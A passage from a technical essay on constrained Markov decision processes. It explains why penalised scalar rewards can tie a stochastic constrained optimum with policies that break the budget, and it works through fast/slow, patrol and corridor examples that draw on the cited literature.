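For a policy within the budget, the added term is never negative. So $g(\lambda)$ is never below $P$, the constrained optimal value. Strong duality means that the lowest value of $g$ equals $P$. This holds here because the constrained problem is a linear program with a feasible solution and a bounded optimum, so some multiplier $\lambda^*$ satisfies $g(\lambda^*) = P$. Then

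$$P = r\cdot\mu^* \;\le\; r\cdot\mu^* + \lambda^*(B - c\cdot\mu^*) \;\le\; g(\lambda^*) = P.$$

Both inequalities must be equalities. The second then shows that $\mu^*$ maximises the penalised reward $r - \lambda^* c$, and the first shows that either $\lambda^*$ is zero or $\mu^*$ meets the constraint with equality. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) states the conclusion for long-run average rewards: the constrained optima are a subset of the policies that maximise the penalised reward at $\lambda^*$.

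In the fast/slow problem with a budget of 0.7, the agent goes fast wherever the penalised reward for doing so, $4-\lambda$ or $2-\lambda$, is positive. The dual function is therefore

$$g(\lambda) = \begin{cases} 3 - 0.3\lambda & \text{if } 0 \le \lambda \le 2,\\ 2 + 0.2\lambda & \text{if } 2 \le \lambda \le 4,\\ 0.7\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \ge 4. \end{cases}$$

Its lowest value, at $\lambda = 2$, is 2.4, which matches the constrained optimum. At this $\lambda$, going fast is worth 2 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, so every policy on the edge $p_1 = 1$ is optimal. As a check, the penalised returns $3 - 2 \times 1$, $2 - 2 \times 0.5$ and $2.4 - 2 \times 0.7$ all equal 1.

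The constrained optimum differs from the policies it ties with in its cost. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, prove a converse to the argument above. If a policy maximises the penalised reward at some $\lambda \ge 0$ and has cost exactly $B$, it solves the constrained problem. Any other policy within the budget incurs no greater penalty, so if it earned more reward, its penalised return would exceed the maximum. On the edge $p_1 = 1$, only $p_2 = 0.4$ has cost 0.7. The designer therefore still needs the budget to pick a point on the edge that maximises the penalised reward.

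Strong duality also depends on letting the agent randomise. If only deterministic policies were allowed, $g$ would be the same function, with the same minimum of 2.4, because every penalised problem has a deterministic solution. But the best deterministic policy within the budget returns 2, which leaves a gap of 0.4.

*Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) describes the practical effect in planning problems where the agent must reach a goal. An earlier method for finding deterministic plans first computes the multiplier, then goes through deterministic policies in a computationally intensive second stage until it finds the best one.

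There is probably no fast general way to decide whether some deterministic policy meets the constraints. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The proof turns a directed graph with $N$ points into an MDP in which the agent moves along the arrows and receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves a chosen starting point. A deterministic policy has a return of exactly $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ if and only if it follows a loop that visits every point once. Two constraints, an upper and a lower bound, can require exactly that return. A fast way to decide whether some deterministic policy meets them would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a graph has such a loop and is known to be NP-hard.

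### From "a maximiser" to "the maximiser"

The optimal multiplier makes the constrained optimum one of the policies that maximise the penalised reward, but not necessarily the only one. An ordinary learning algorithm that maximises this reward without the constraint may therefore return a policy that does not solve the constrained problem. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the assumption that any maximiser the algorithm returns will solve it. When the constrained optimum is strictly stochastic, the maximisers include at least a line segment of occupancy measures.

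Szepesvári compares the situation to rock, paper and scissors. If Bob plays all three with equal probability, every strategy gives Alice expected winnings of zero, so "always rock" is a best reply to his current strategy. But Alice must also play all three with equal probability to leave Bob nothing to exploit. If she always plays rock, for example, he can switch to "always paper" and win every time.

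In a constrained MDP, the agent takes Alice's part and an opponent who sets the price of cost takes Bob's. The agent's score is its return plus the price times the unspent budget, and the opponent wants that score to be low. At a price of 2 in the fast/slow problem, all the policies on the edge score 2.4. They differ in what happens when the price changes:

- "Always fast" scores $3 - 0.3\lambda$, so the opponent can push its score down without limit by raising the price.
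- "Fast only in state 1" scores $2 + 0.2\lambda$, so the opponent can cut its score to 2 by lowering the price to zero.
- The constrained optimum scores 2.4 at every price, because it has neither a surplus nor a deficit.

The last line also reveals a gap in the argument that precedes the question of ties. As Szepesvári presents it, that argument takes $\lambda^*$ to be the opponent's best response to the constrained optimum. When the optimum meets the constraint with equality, every multiplier is an equally good response, but most multipliers do not make that policy optimal. At $\lambda = 1$, for example, it scores 2.4 and "always fast" scores 2.7. The right multiplier has to come from minimising the dual function, which takes all policies into account.

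Several later papers repeat the warning, arguing that the penalised problem always has a deterministic solution but the constrained problem may not. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument to prove that for some convex objectives, no fixed reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the objective.

This argument shows that the tied deterministic policies fail to solve the constrained problem, but not whether they exceed the budget or leave part of it unused. The theorem shows that at least one of them exceeds it, and that this holds for every scalar Markov reward, whether or not the designer built it from the original reward and cost.

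### How much randomisation a budget requires

When a budget binds, the optimal policy is usually randomised. Let the budget in the fast/slow problem vary from 0 to 1. Going fast uses the same amount of the budget in both states but earns twice as much reward in state 1, so the agent allocates the budget to state 1 first and uses what remains in state 2.

| Budget $B$ | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Return | Deterministic? |
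|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | $2B$ | 0 | $4B$ | no |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 1 | $2B-1$ | $1+2B$ | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | yes |

Only three budgets in this range give a deterministic optimum, and for those a penalised reward can make the optimum uniquely optimal. For example, with a budget of 0.5, a penalty of 3 makes going fast worth 1 in state 1 and $-1$ in state 2, so "fast only in state 1" is the only optimal policy.

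The pattern is general. If there is one budget, and it lies between the lowest achievable cost and the lowest cost of any policy that is optimal without the constraint, then every constrained optimum has a cost equal to the budget. A constrained optimum with a lower cost would also be optimal without the constraint, but all such policies exceed the budget. A deterministic policy can therefore be a constrained optimum only if its cost equals the budget. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so this happens for only finitely many budgets.

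Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, name extreme limits as an exception to the fallacy. They write that when a limit is close to the highest or lowest achievable value, one of the rewards dominates and an ordinary MDP has nearly the same solution. This is true as an approximation. With a budget of 0.99, the optimum in the example goes fast in state 2 with probability 0.98 and returns 2.98, while "always fast" returns 3 and exceeds the budget by only 0.01. But the constrained optimum is still strictly stochastic and still tied with a policy that breaks the constraint.

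But the agent rarely needs much randomness. Beutler and Ross study one constraint on long-run average cost, in a model where the agent can reach one particular state from every state under any deterministic policy. They prove that, apart from some borderline cases, an optimal policy is either deterministic or has the agent toss a biased coin at each step to choose between two deterministic policies. A note added in proof strengthens the result so that the agent randomises between two actions in at most one state.

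Their proof raises the price $\lambda$ from zero and follows the cost of the policies that are optimal at each price. This cost never rises. To see why, suppose one policy has return $R$ and cost $K$ and is optimal at price $\lambda$, and another has return $R'$ and cost $K'$ and is optimal at a higher price $\lambda'$. Then

$$R - \lambda K \ge R' - \lambda K' \quad\text{and}\quad R' - \lambda' K' \ge R - \lambda' K.$$

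Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda' - \lambda)(K - K') \ge 0$, so $K' \le K$. At some $\lambda$, the cost either equals the budget or jumps past it. If it jumps, two deterministic policies are optimal at that $\lambda$, one over the budget and one under it. Choosing between them with a biased coin gives a mixed policy whose cost varies continuously with the bias, from one policy's cost to the other's, so some bias meets the budget exactly. By the converse above, that mixed policy is a constrained optimum. In the fast/slow problem, the cost drops from 1 to 0.5 as $\lambda$ passes 2, skipping the budget of 0.7.

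Beutler and Ross add that tossing a coin between two equally good policies can lower the return. Grand-Clément's five-state problem is an example. The return does not fall here because both policies take maximising actions in every state.

Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, shows that with $K$ limits on long-run average cost, the agent never needs to randomise in more than $K$ states. Ross assumes finitely many states and actions, and that the process settles into a single group of states under every deterministic policy. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, prove a similar bound for discounted problems, even with a countably infinite set of states, where some optimal stationary policy uses at most $K$ more actions than a deterministic policy would.

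In a finite problem, the bound follows from the equation count in the previous section, because each binding budget allows the agent at most one extra action.

The agent can also randomise just once, at the start. Denardo and colleagues show that with $K$ constraints, it can draw one of at most $K+1$ deterministic policies and follow it for the whole run, and that these policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. In the fast/slow problem, the agent follows "always fast" in 40% of runs and "fast only in state 1" in the other 60%. The optimum therefore includes a policy that breaks the constraint, but the agent follows it in few enough runs to keep the average cost at 0.7.

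A stationary policy that randomises in one state may do so infinitely often over a run. Feinberg and Shwartz also construct optimal policies that stop randomising after a finite number of steps and are deterministic and stationary from then on. Ross shows that, for a single constraint, a round-robin policy, which uses memory instead of randomisation, is also optimal.

### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the limits of penalised rewards with a patrol task. An agent moves between three places, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ it must go to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it can stay or return to $R_0$. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and within those limits as much time as possible in $R_0$. Rewards are averaged over the long run instead of discounted and summed.

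The agent must spend at least two thirds of its time outside $R_0$, so it can spend at most one third there. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues reach this limit with a policy that chooses between the two available actions with equal probability in every place, so the agent spends one third of its time in each place.

Suppose the agent starts in $R_0$. Transitions are deterministic, so every deterministic policy ends up in one of four loops. Let the penalised reward be 1 in $R_0$, $\lambda_1$ in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in $R_2$, leaving out constants that affect all policies equally.

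| Loop | Time in $R_0$ | Time in $R_1$ | Time in $R_2$ | Average penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in $R_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | $\lambda_1$ |
| Stay in $R_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | $\lambda_2$ |
| Alternate between $R_0$ and $R_1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | $(1+\lambda_1)/2$ |
| Alternate between $R_0$ and $R_2$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | $(1+\lambda_2)/2$ |

Each loop leaves out $R_1$ or $R_2$ and so breaks a requirement. If both multipliers are below 1, the best loops spend half the time in $R_0$. If either is above 1, the best policy is to stay in whichever of $R_1$ and $R_2$ has the larger multiplier. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that the fair-coin policy is optimal only if $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$, and then every policy is optimal. Knowing the optimal multipliers doesn't help in this problem, because choosing a good policy from the tied ones is the original task.

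Their list of cases omits a few ties, but none of them changes the conclusion. If the multipliers are equal and below 1, the agent still spends half its time in $R_0$, which leaves too little for the other two places. If they are equal and above 1, it never returns to $R_0$ after leaving. If one equals 1 and the other is smaller, it neglects the place with the smaller multiplier.

The claim in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* is about weighted sums of the three given rewards. To cover every scalar reward, we can use the polytope of long-run behaviours. Zahavy and colleagues define it by flow equations in which the entries add up to 1 and the flow into each state equals the flow out. In this example, the agent moves from $R_0$ to $R_1$ as often as it comes back, and likewise for $R_2$, so the polytope is a tetrahedron with the four loops as its corners.

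The theorem does not apply directly, because the fair-coin policy is not the only optimum. Let the agent go from $R_0$ to $R_1$ with probability $p$, leave $R_1$ with probability $p$, and leave $R_2$ with probability $1-p$, for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. If $m_0$, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the shares of time in the three places, balancing the flows gives

$$m_1\, p = m_0\, p, \qquad m_2\,(1-p) = m_0\,(1-p),$$

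so all three shares equal one third. With $p = 0.9$, for instance, the agent seldom goes to $R_2$ but stays there for ten steps on average when it does. These policies have different occupancy measures, since moves from $R_0$ to $R_1$ make up a share $p/3$ of all steps.

The part of the theorem about breaking constraints still holds without uniqueness, provided that no deterministic policy solves the constrained problem. The proof uses uniqueness only to rule out such a policy. The monitoring problem satisfies this weaker assumption because no deterministic policy meets its requirements.

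The tie is also as wide as it could be. The policy with parameter $p$ is a mixture of the four loops with these weights:

| Loop | Weight |
|---|---|
| Stay in $R_1$ | $(1-p)/3$ |
| Stay in $R_2$ | $p/3$ |
| Alternate between $R_0$ and $R_1$ | $2p/3$ |
| Alternate between $R_0$ and $R_2$ | $2(1-p)/3$ |

All four weights are positive, so the policy lies in the interior of the tetrahedron, and the smallest face that contains it is the whole polytope. Any scalar Markov reward that makes this policy optimal therefore makes every policy optimal. Such a reward need not be a weighted sum of the original three. For example, a reward of 2 for each move out of $R_0$, 0 for each move back and 1 for staying put makes every loop average 1 per step.

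The claim about deterministic policies depends on the starting state. If the agent started in each place with probability one third, it could alternate between $R_0$ and $R_1$ when it started in either, and stay in $R_2$ when it started there. This policy is deterministic and meets both requirements on average over runs, although no single run meets them. The policies with $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 would still be tied with everything else.

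## Which assumptions the proofs need

The proofs so far assume a finite MDP, discounting, a reward that depends only on the current state and action, and an agent that can choose its action separately in every state. The tie remains if rewards depend on history or returns are long-run averages. It can disappear if the agent cannot tell some states apart or if the states form a continuum.

### Rewards that depend on history

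Let the reward at each step depend on everything that has happened so far. Write $\xi$ for a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in a run, and $G(\xi)$ for its total discounted reward. The expected return is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{\xi} \Pr{}^{\pi}(\xi)\, G(\xi),$$

with an integral in place of the sum if runs never end. This is linear in the distribution over trajectories. According to Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, the set of these distributions is convex, and the set of occupancy measures is a projection of it.

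An agent that randomises could instead draw one action for each possible history before the run starts, then follow the resulting deterministic policy with memory. Averaged over draws, the distribution over trajectories is the same, so the return of the randomised policy is an average of the returns of deterministic policies. If the randomised policy is optimal, the draw gives an optimal deterministic policy with probability 1. If it also randomises after some history it reaches, at least two of these optimal deterministic policies produce different trajectories.

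For example, suppose an agent chooses A or B twice and earns 1 if the choices differ. Choosing by a fair coin and then switching is optimal, but so are "A then B" and "B then A". All three policies use A and B equally often on average. Tossing a fair coin both times does too, but it earns only 0.5 in expectation. With history-dependent rewards, "uniquely optimal" must therefore refer to the distribution over trajectories instead of the occupancy measure.

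By the averaging argument in the previous section, some tied policy still exceeds the budget unless a deterministic policy with memory solves the constrained problem. Altman and Shwartz note that, for long-run averages with a single recurrent class, deterministic policies with memory can produce every achievable set of frequencies. One of them therefore solves the constrained problem, so the randomised policy is no longer the only solution.

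Risk aversion gives rewards that are non-Markov. Skalse and Abate compare a certain return of 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher mean, but an agent that maximises the expected square root of its return prefers the certain 5, by 2.24 to 1.66. They prove that if $\gamma \ge 0.5$ and two Markov rewards rank all sequences of state-action pairs identically, then one return is a linear rescaling of the other plus a constant. So no Markov reward's return can equal the square root of another's on every sequence, unless that return is constant. Yet the expected square root is still linear in the distribution over trajectories, and this linearity produces the tie even without a Markov reward, so an agent that maximises the expected square root never needs to randomise.

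### States the agent cannot tell apart

A standard textbook example is a corridor of three states with a goal beyond the rightmost one. The agent starts in the leftmost state and loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. The actions "right" and "left" work normally in the two outer states, except that "left" has no effect in the leftmost one. In the middle state, the two actions are swapped. All three states look the same to the agent and it has no memory, so its policy is a single number, the probability $p$ of choosing right.

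Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be the expected numbers of steps to the goal from the left-hand, middle and right-hand places. Then

$$x_1 = 1 + p\,x_2 + (1-p)\,x_1, \qquad x_2 = 1 + p\,x_1 + (1-p)\,x_3, \qquad x_3 = 1 + (1-p)\,x_2,$$

and solving for the starting place gives

$$x_1 = \frac{4}{p} + \frac{2}{1-p}.$$

This function is strictly convex and has its only minimum where $p/(1-p) = \sqrt2$, at $p = 2-\sqrt2 \approx 0.586$. The agent then needs $6 + 4\sqrt2 \approx 11.66$ steps on average. The policies "always right" and "always left" never reach the goal. So a scalar Markov reward of $-1$ per step makes a randomised policy uniquely optimal among the policies available to this agent. With a discount factor of 0.9 the best probability is still about 0.60, so the lack of discounting does not explain the result.

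The proof of the face theorem writes an optimal occupancy measure as an average of corners and relies on the agent being able to follow the policy at each corner. That step fails in the corridor because the agent can follow only two of the eight deterministic policies, the ones that take the same action in every state. The best of the eight chooses right, left, right and reaches the goal in three steps.

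Averaging occupancy measures also fails here, because the agent cannot tell the three places apart and must go right with the same probability $p$ in each. It needs 12 steps on average at both $p = \tfrac12$ and $p = \tfrac23$. The equal mixture of the two occupancy measures takes 12 steps too, but producing it requires going right with probability 0.583 in the left-hand place, 0.588 in the middle and 0.571 on the right, which this agent cannot do. Its achievable occupancy measures form a curve instead of a polytope, and a linear function can have its maximum at a single point partway along a curve.

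The agent must also lack memory for this to work. If it could count its steps, it would go right, left, right instead of randomising. Hiding the state does not always produce a unique randomised optimum. In the fast/slow problem, an agent that could not see its state would go fast with the same probability $p$ in both states. Its return under any reward would be a constant plus a multiple of $p$, so either the best policy would be always fast or always slow, or every $p$ would be equally good.

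### Long-run averages and several recurrent classes

A recurrent class is a set of states that the agent, once inside, never leaves and keeps revisiting. A policy may lead to different classes in different runs, and the starting state can then affect its long-run average reward.

The tie still occurs despite this complication. A finite MDP with average reward always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. If some policy's long-run frequencies lay outside the convex hull of the deterministic policies' frequencies, a hyperplane would separate them from the hull. Its coefficients would define a reward under which this policy beat every deterministic one, which is impossible. So every policy's frequencies are a weighted average of deterministic policies' frequencies, and if the policy is optimal, so are all the deterministic policies in that average. The first step of this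 argument fails in the corridor, where neither of the available deterministic policies is optimal.

With average reward, the construction of a stationary policy from a point of the polytope can fail. Suppose an agent starts in state 1 of two states and can stay or switch in each. No stationary policy makes it spend half the time in each state with a switching rate of zero. An agent that sometimes leaves state 1 but never leaves state 2 ends up staying in state 2, while one that sometimes leaves both keeps switching. The agent can get arbitrarily close to the even split with no switching by switching rarely, but some points on the boundary of the polytope cannot be reached.

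*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) shows that strong duality holds over stationary policies in weakly communicating MDPs despite such gaps. In these MDPs, the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. The frequencies of stationary policies may form a non-convex set, but the set contains every corner of the polytope and its whole relative interior, which is enough for this duality. The best constrained value may still be a limit that no stationary policy attains. The paper leaves open whether the result extends to multichain problems, in which a policy can have several recurrent classes and the agent may be unable to travel between them.

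Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) describes a multichain problem in which the unique constrained optimum violates Bellman's principle, the rule that an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it reaches. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) restate the problem with numbers in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. Half the runs enter chain 1, and the other half reach a state $y$, where action $a$ leads to chain 2 and action $b$ to chain 3. The agent never leaves a chain once it enters. Rewards per step are 0, 10 and 20 in chains 1, 2 and 3. The agent spends 20% of its time in bad states in chain 1 and 10% in chain 3, and the expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

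Taking $b$ gives an expected share of $0.5 \times (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15$, which exceeds the limit of 0.125, so the agent must take $a$. But if it had started in $y$, it would have taken $b$, which gives more reward and has a share of only 0.1. Chong and colleagues explain that Chain 1 uses part of the budget. It exceeds the limit by 0.075 in half the runs, so the runs through $y$ must average at least 0.075 below the limit, at 0.05 or less.

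This violation does not by itself prevent a scalar reward from making the constrained optimum uniquely optimal. Haviv's optimum is deterministic. If the share of bad states in chain 2 is 0.05, a penalty of 300 for each step in a bad state makes $a$ worth $10 - 15 = -5$ per step and $b$ worth $20 - 30 = -10$, so $a$ is the only optimal choice. If chain 2 has no bad states, however, no scalar reward can make the constrained optimum uniquely optimal. The best policy within the limit then takes $b$ with probability 0.5, which makes the share of bad states exactly $0.5 \times (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.125$. Any reward that makes this policy optimal must make $a$ and $b$ equally good at $y$, so always taking $b$ is also optimal, even though it breaks the limit.

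Haviv's remedy is a sample-path constraint, which must hold with probability 1. No policy could meet one in this example, because chain 1 alone exceeds the limit. When some policy meets such a constraint, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* shows that a nearly optimal stationary policy exists. Under such a constraint, tossing a coin to choose between a safe chain and an unsafe one no longer helps, but randomising within a chain still can. In the monitoring problem, for example, the fair-coin policy meets both requirements in the long run with probability 1.

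### Continuous states

A distribution is atomless if no single state has positive probability. Feinberg and Piunovskiy consider discounted problems with finitely many rewards and costs, all bounded, in which the starting distribution and all transitions are atomless. They prove that for every policy there is a deterministic stationary policy with the same expected total for each reward and cost. So if such a problem has a constrained optimum, it has a deterministic one.

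In the fast/slow problem, suppose the agent also observes a number $u$, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, that has no effect on transitions, rewards or costs. The agent can then always go fast in state 1 and go fast in state 2 only when $u < 0.4$. This policy is deterministic, because the randomness is now in the state instead of the agent's choice, and it has a return of 2.4 and a cost of exactly 0.7.

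A scalar Markov reward can now make a constrained optimum uniquely optimal. One such reward is always 0 for going slow and is 1 for going fast in state 1. For going fast in state 2, it is 1 if $u < 0.4$ and $-1$ otherwise. Under this reward, the policy above is the only optimal one, apart from the action at $u = 0.4$, which has probability zero. The theorem still stands because the constrained problem no longer has a unique optimum. Going fast in state 2 when $u > 0.6$ also solves it, as does the original coin toss.

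This workaround does not need a continuum of values for $u$. If $u$ took ten equally likely values, the agent could go fast on four of them. With three equally likely values, the agent could not go fast with probability exactly 0.4, and the best deterministic policy within the budget would go fast in state 2 a third of the time, for a return of 2.33.

*On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) extends the result to more general state spaces and drops the atomless assumption. Without that assumption, the agent can match any policy's expected totals on $d$ criteria by randomising in each state between the actions of at most $d+1$ deterministic policies. With one reward and one cost, $d = 2$, so the agent needs at most three policies. The constrained optimum in the fast/slow problem needs only two, because it lies on the edge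 of the set of achievable returns and costs.

### Three demands on a reward

Unique optimality is one standard for whether a reward expresses a constrained problem. A weaker standard requires only that the constrained optimum be among the optimal policies. The penalised reward at the optimal multiplier meets this weaker standard, but so does a reward of zero everywhere, so a reward can meet it without giving the agent any information about the problem.

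Skalse and Abate prefer the stronger standard, which requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. They prefer it because learning algorithms seldom find the optimum in complex environments, so the reward also has to order the imperfect policies that the algorithms do find. For a constrained problem, they rank every policy within the budget above every policy that exceeds it. They order policies within the budget by return and the others by cost, from lowest to highest.

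Their Theorem 1 covers any ordering that depends only on the expected totals of several given rewards. If some scalar Markov reward reproduces the ordering, then a fixed weighted sum of the given rewards does so too. The reason is that policies with identical totals are tied in the ordering, so the new reward must give them identical returns. A linear function that is constant whenever several others are constant is a weighted sum of them, up to an added constant. (The proof cites a lemma that the set of occupancy measures is open in the smallest flat space containing it. The polytope is in fact closed, but the argument needs only a point in its relative interior.)

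A corollary is that no scalar Markov reward reproduces the constrained ordering, except in degenerate cases where every policy meets the constraint, no policy exceeds the threshold, or the return and the constrained quantity rank policies identically.

Four deterministic policies are enough to see this in the fast/slow problem. With a budget of 0.7, the correct order from best to worst is fast only in state 1, fast only in state 2, always slow, always fast. Under any reward, though,

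$$J(\text{always fast}) = J(\text{state 1 only}) + J(\text{state 2 only}) - J(\text{always slow}).$$

If "fast only in state 1" beats "always slow", as it should, then "always fast" must beat "fast only in state 2", so "always fast" cannot rank last even though it is the worst policy.

The same calculation applies when the budget is 0.5. The constrained optimum is then deterministic, and a penalty of 3 makes it uniquely optimal. With this penalty, "always fast" and "always slow" each have a return of 0, and "fast only in state 2" has a return of $-0.5$.

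| Can some scalar Markov reward ... | Budget 0.5 (deterministic optimum) | Budget 0.7 (stochastic optimum) |
|---|---|---|
| make the constrained optimum optimal? | yes | yes |
| make it uniquely optimal? | yes | no |
| rank all policies correctly? | no | no |

Only the middle demand separates the two budgets. It is also the right demand for a designer who plans to drop the constraint and accept whichever maximiser an algorithm returns. If the algorithm may stop before reaching the maximum, the ranking also matters, and a scalar reward can then mislead even when the constrained optimum is deterministic.

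### Can a tie-breaking rule choose the right policy?

A defender of scalar rewards could accept the tie and add a rule for choosing among the optimal policies. With a budget of 0.7 and a penalty of 2, the tied policies all go fast in state 1. They differ only in $p_2$, the probability of going fast in state 2, whose correct value is 0.4.

| Rule | $p_2$ | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest original reward | 1 | 3 | 1 |
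| Lowest cost | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Equal chances for tied actions | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Highest original reward with cost at most 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

Only the last rule in the table works, and it restates the constraint. For every budget $B$ strictly between 0.5 and 1, the optimal multiplier is 2, so the penalised reward and the set of tied policies are the same. But the correct $p_2$ is $2B - 1$, which changes with the budget. Any rule that uses only the MDP, the original reward, the cost and the multiplier gives one answer for the whole range, so it is right for at most one budget.

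The designer could encode the budget in the reward, for instance by setting the reward for going fast in state 1 to 0.4 and telling the agent to use that number as its probability in state 2. The reward and this rule would then together encode the constraint, and the agent would not choose $p_2$ by maximising reward.

Breaking ties with a second scalar reward does not work either, even if the designer chooses it with the budget in mind. Maximising a second linear function over a face gives a face of that face, which on an edge means one end or the whole edge. The same holds for every further reward, so a chain of rewards in strict order of priority always leaves a deterministic policy among the optima and can never single out a point partway along an edge.

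## How easily the tie at the optimal multiplier is broken

A designer who replaces a budget with a penalty has to find the optimal multiplier, and will seldom find it exactly. In the fast/slow problem with a budget of 0.7, the optimal multiplier is 2. At 1.99, the only optimal policy is "always fast", which exceeds the budget by 0.3. At 2.01, it is "fast only in state 1", which leaves 0.2 of the budget unused. A smaller error still gives one of these two policies, so it brings the designer no closer to the constrained optimum.

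### Four lines and a kink

The dual function shows where the jump comes from. Fix a policy and let the price $\lambda$ vary. The policy's score, its return plus the price times the unspent budget, is then a straight line in $\lambda$. The four deterministic policies give four lines:

| Policy | Return | Budget minus cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 3 | $-0.3$ | $3 - 0.3\lambda$ |
| Fast only in state 1 | 2 | $0.2$ | $2 + 0.2\lambda$ |
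| Fast only in state 2 | 1 | $0.2$ | $1 + 0.2\lambda$ |
| Always slow | 0 | $0.7$ | $0.7\lambda$ |

Every penalised problem has a deterministic optimal policy, so $g(\lambda)$ is the height of the highest line at $\lambda$. The first line is highest until it meets the second at $\lambda = 2$, and the second is highest until it meets the fourth at $\lambda = 4$. The third runs parallel to the second, one unit lower, so it is never highest. This gives the three pieces of $g$ found earlier, with the minimum of 2.4 at the kink $\lambda = 2$.

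The slope of each piece is the budget minus the cost of the policy that is optimal there. At the kink, the slope jumps from $-0.3$ to $0.2$. It would be zero for a policy whose cost equals the budget, but no deterministic policy has that cost. A mixture of the two tied policies does if the weight $w$ on "always fast" satisfies $-0.3w + 0.2(1-w) = 0$, which gives $w = 0.4$. This is the probability of going fast in state 2 under the constrained optimum.

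Sun and Pappas (2026) prove a general version for several constraints in *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*. Their scheduler decides which sensor should report on which of several changing sources, subject to limits on how often the sensors transmit. Because this is a minimisation problem, the penalised value is the lowest of finitely many linear functions of the multipliers, one for each deterministic policy. At a kink, the possible slopes are all the weighted averages of the tied policies' transmission frequencies.

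They also computed a case with three sources and two sensors, in which the sensors together may transmit in at most half of the time slots. As the multiplier varies, the transmission frequency of the optimal deterministic policy moves in steps. One half lies between two of the frequencies it takes, so the constrained optimum has to randomise. In *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints*, Luo and Pappas (2024) find the same stepwise pattern for a single constraint and, like Beutler and Ross, an optimum that mixes at most two deterministic policies.

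### Errors in the price

At a multiplier of 1.99, going fast in state 2 is worth $2 - 1.99 = 0.01$. At 2.01 it is worth $-0.01$. Only the sign affects the agent's choice, so an error of one billionth in the multiplier has the same effect as an error of 0.01. As the multiplier rises past 2, the optimal policy's return drops from 3 to 2 and its cost from 1 to 0.5.

Another way to measure the jump is to find the budget for which each policy is optimal. By Beutler and Ross's converse, a policy that maximises the penalised reward solves the constrained problem whose budget equals the policy's own cost. "Always fast" is therefore optimal for a budget of 1, and "fast only in state 1" for a budget of 0.5. An error of 0.01 in the multiplier has the same effect as misstating the budget by 0.3 or 0.2, depending on which policy becomes optimal.

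Values behave much better than policies. At a price of 2.01, the best penalised return is $2 - 2.01 \times 0.5 = 0.995$, and the constrained optimum gets $2.4 - 2.01 \times 0.7 = 0.993$. It falls short by only 0.002. In general, a constrained optimum that spends the whole budget has the same score $P$ at every price, so its shortfall at $\lambda$ is $g(\lambda) - P$. Since the slope of $g$ is always the budget minus some policy's cost,

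$$0 \;\le\; g(\lambda) - P \;\le\; |\lambda - \lambda^*| \cdot \max_{\pi} |B - J_c(\pi)|.$$

The shortfall therefore shrinks to zero with the error in the price.

This is little help to a designer who needs the policy itself. Suppose an algorithm stops once it is within 0.005 of the best penalised return. With a multiplier of 2.01, it could output any policy on the edge $p_1 = 1$, where the cost ranges from 0.5 to 1. A near-optimal penalised return therefore gives almost no information about whether the agent is within the budget.

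Sun and Pappas encounter the same difference between values and policies. Their method repeatedly solves the penalised problem, then raises the multiplier on any limit that the resulting policy exceeds and lowers the others. The gap between the dual value and the true optimum fell from 3.7% after 40 rounds to 0.05% after 200, but each round still yields a deterministic policy. To recover the randomised optimum, they propose solving a linear program over the policies from these rounds, subject to the original limits.

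With several constraints, several multipliers may have to be exactly right at once, like the two in the patrol task from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. Some errors in the multipliers are harmless, though, because only the penalised reward has to be exact, and different multipliers can sometimes produce the same one. Sun and Pappas have one limit on all transmissions and another for each sensor, so a transmission by sensor 1 counts towards two limits and incurs both penalties. Raising the overall multiplier and lowering every sensor's multiplier by the same amount leaves the penalised problem unchanged. When they raised sensor 1's own limit past 0.2, the multiplier on that limit dropped from 3.86 to 0, while the overall multiplier rose from 0 to 3.86. The total penalty for using sensor 1 did not change.

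### Errors in the reward

The designer may also get the reward slightly wrong, or may have built it without using multipliers at all. How many rewards make a given policy optimal? The optimality conditions for linear programs, which Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, apply to constrained MDPs, describe all of them. A reward makes the policy optimal exactly when it has the form

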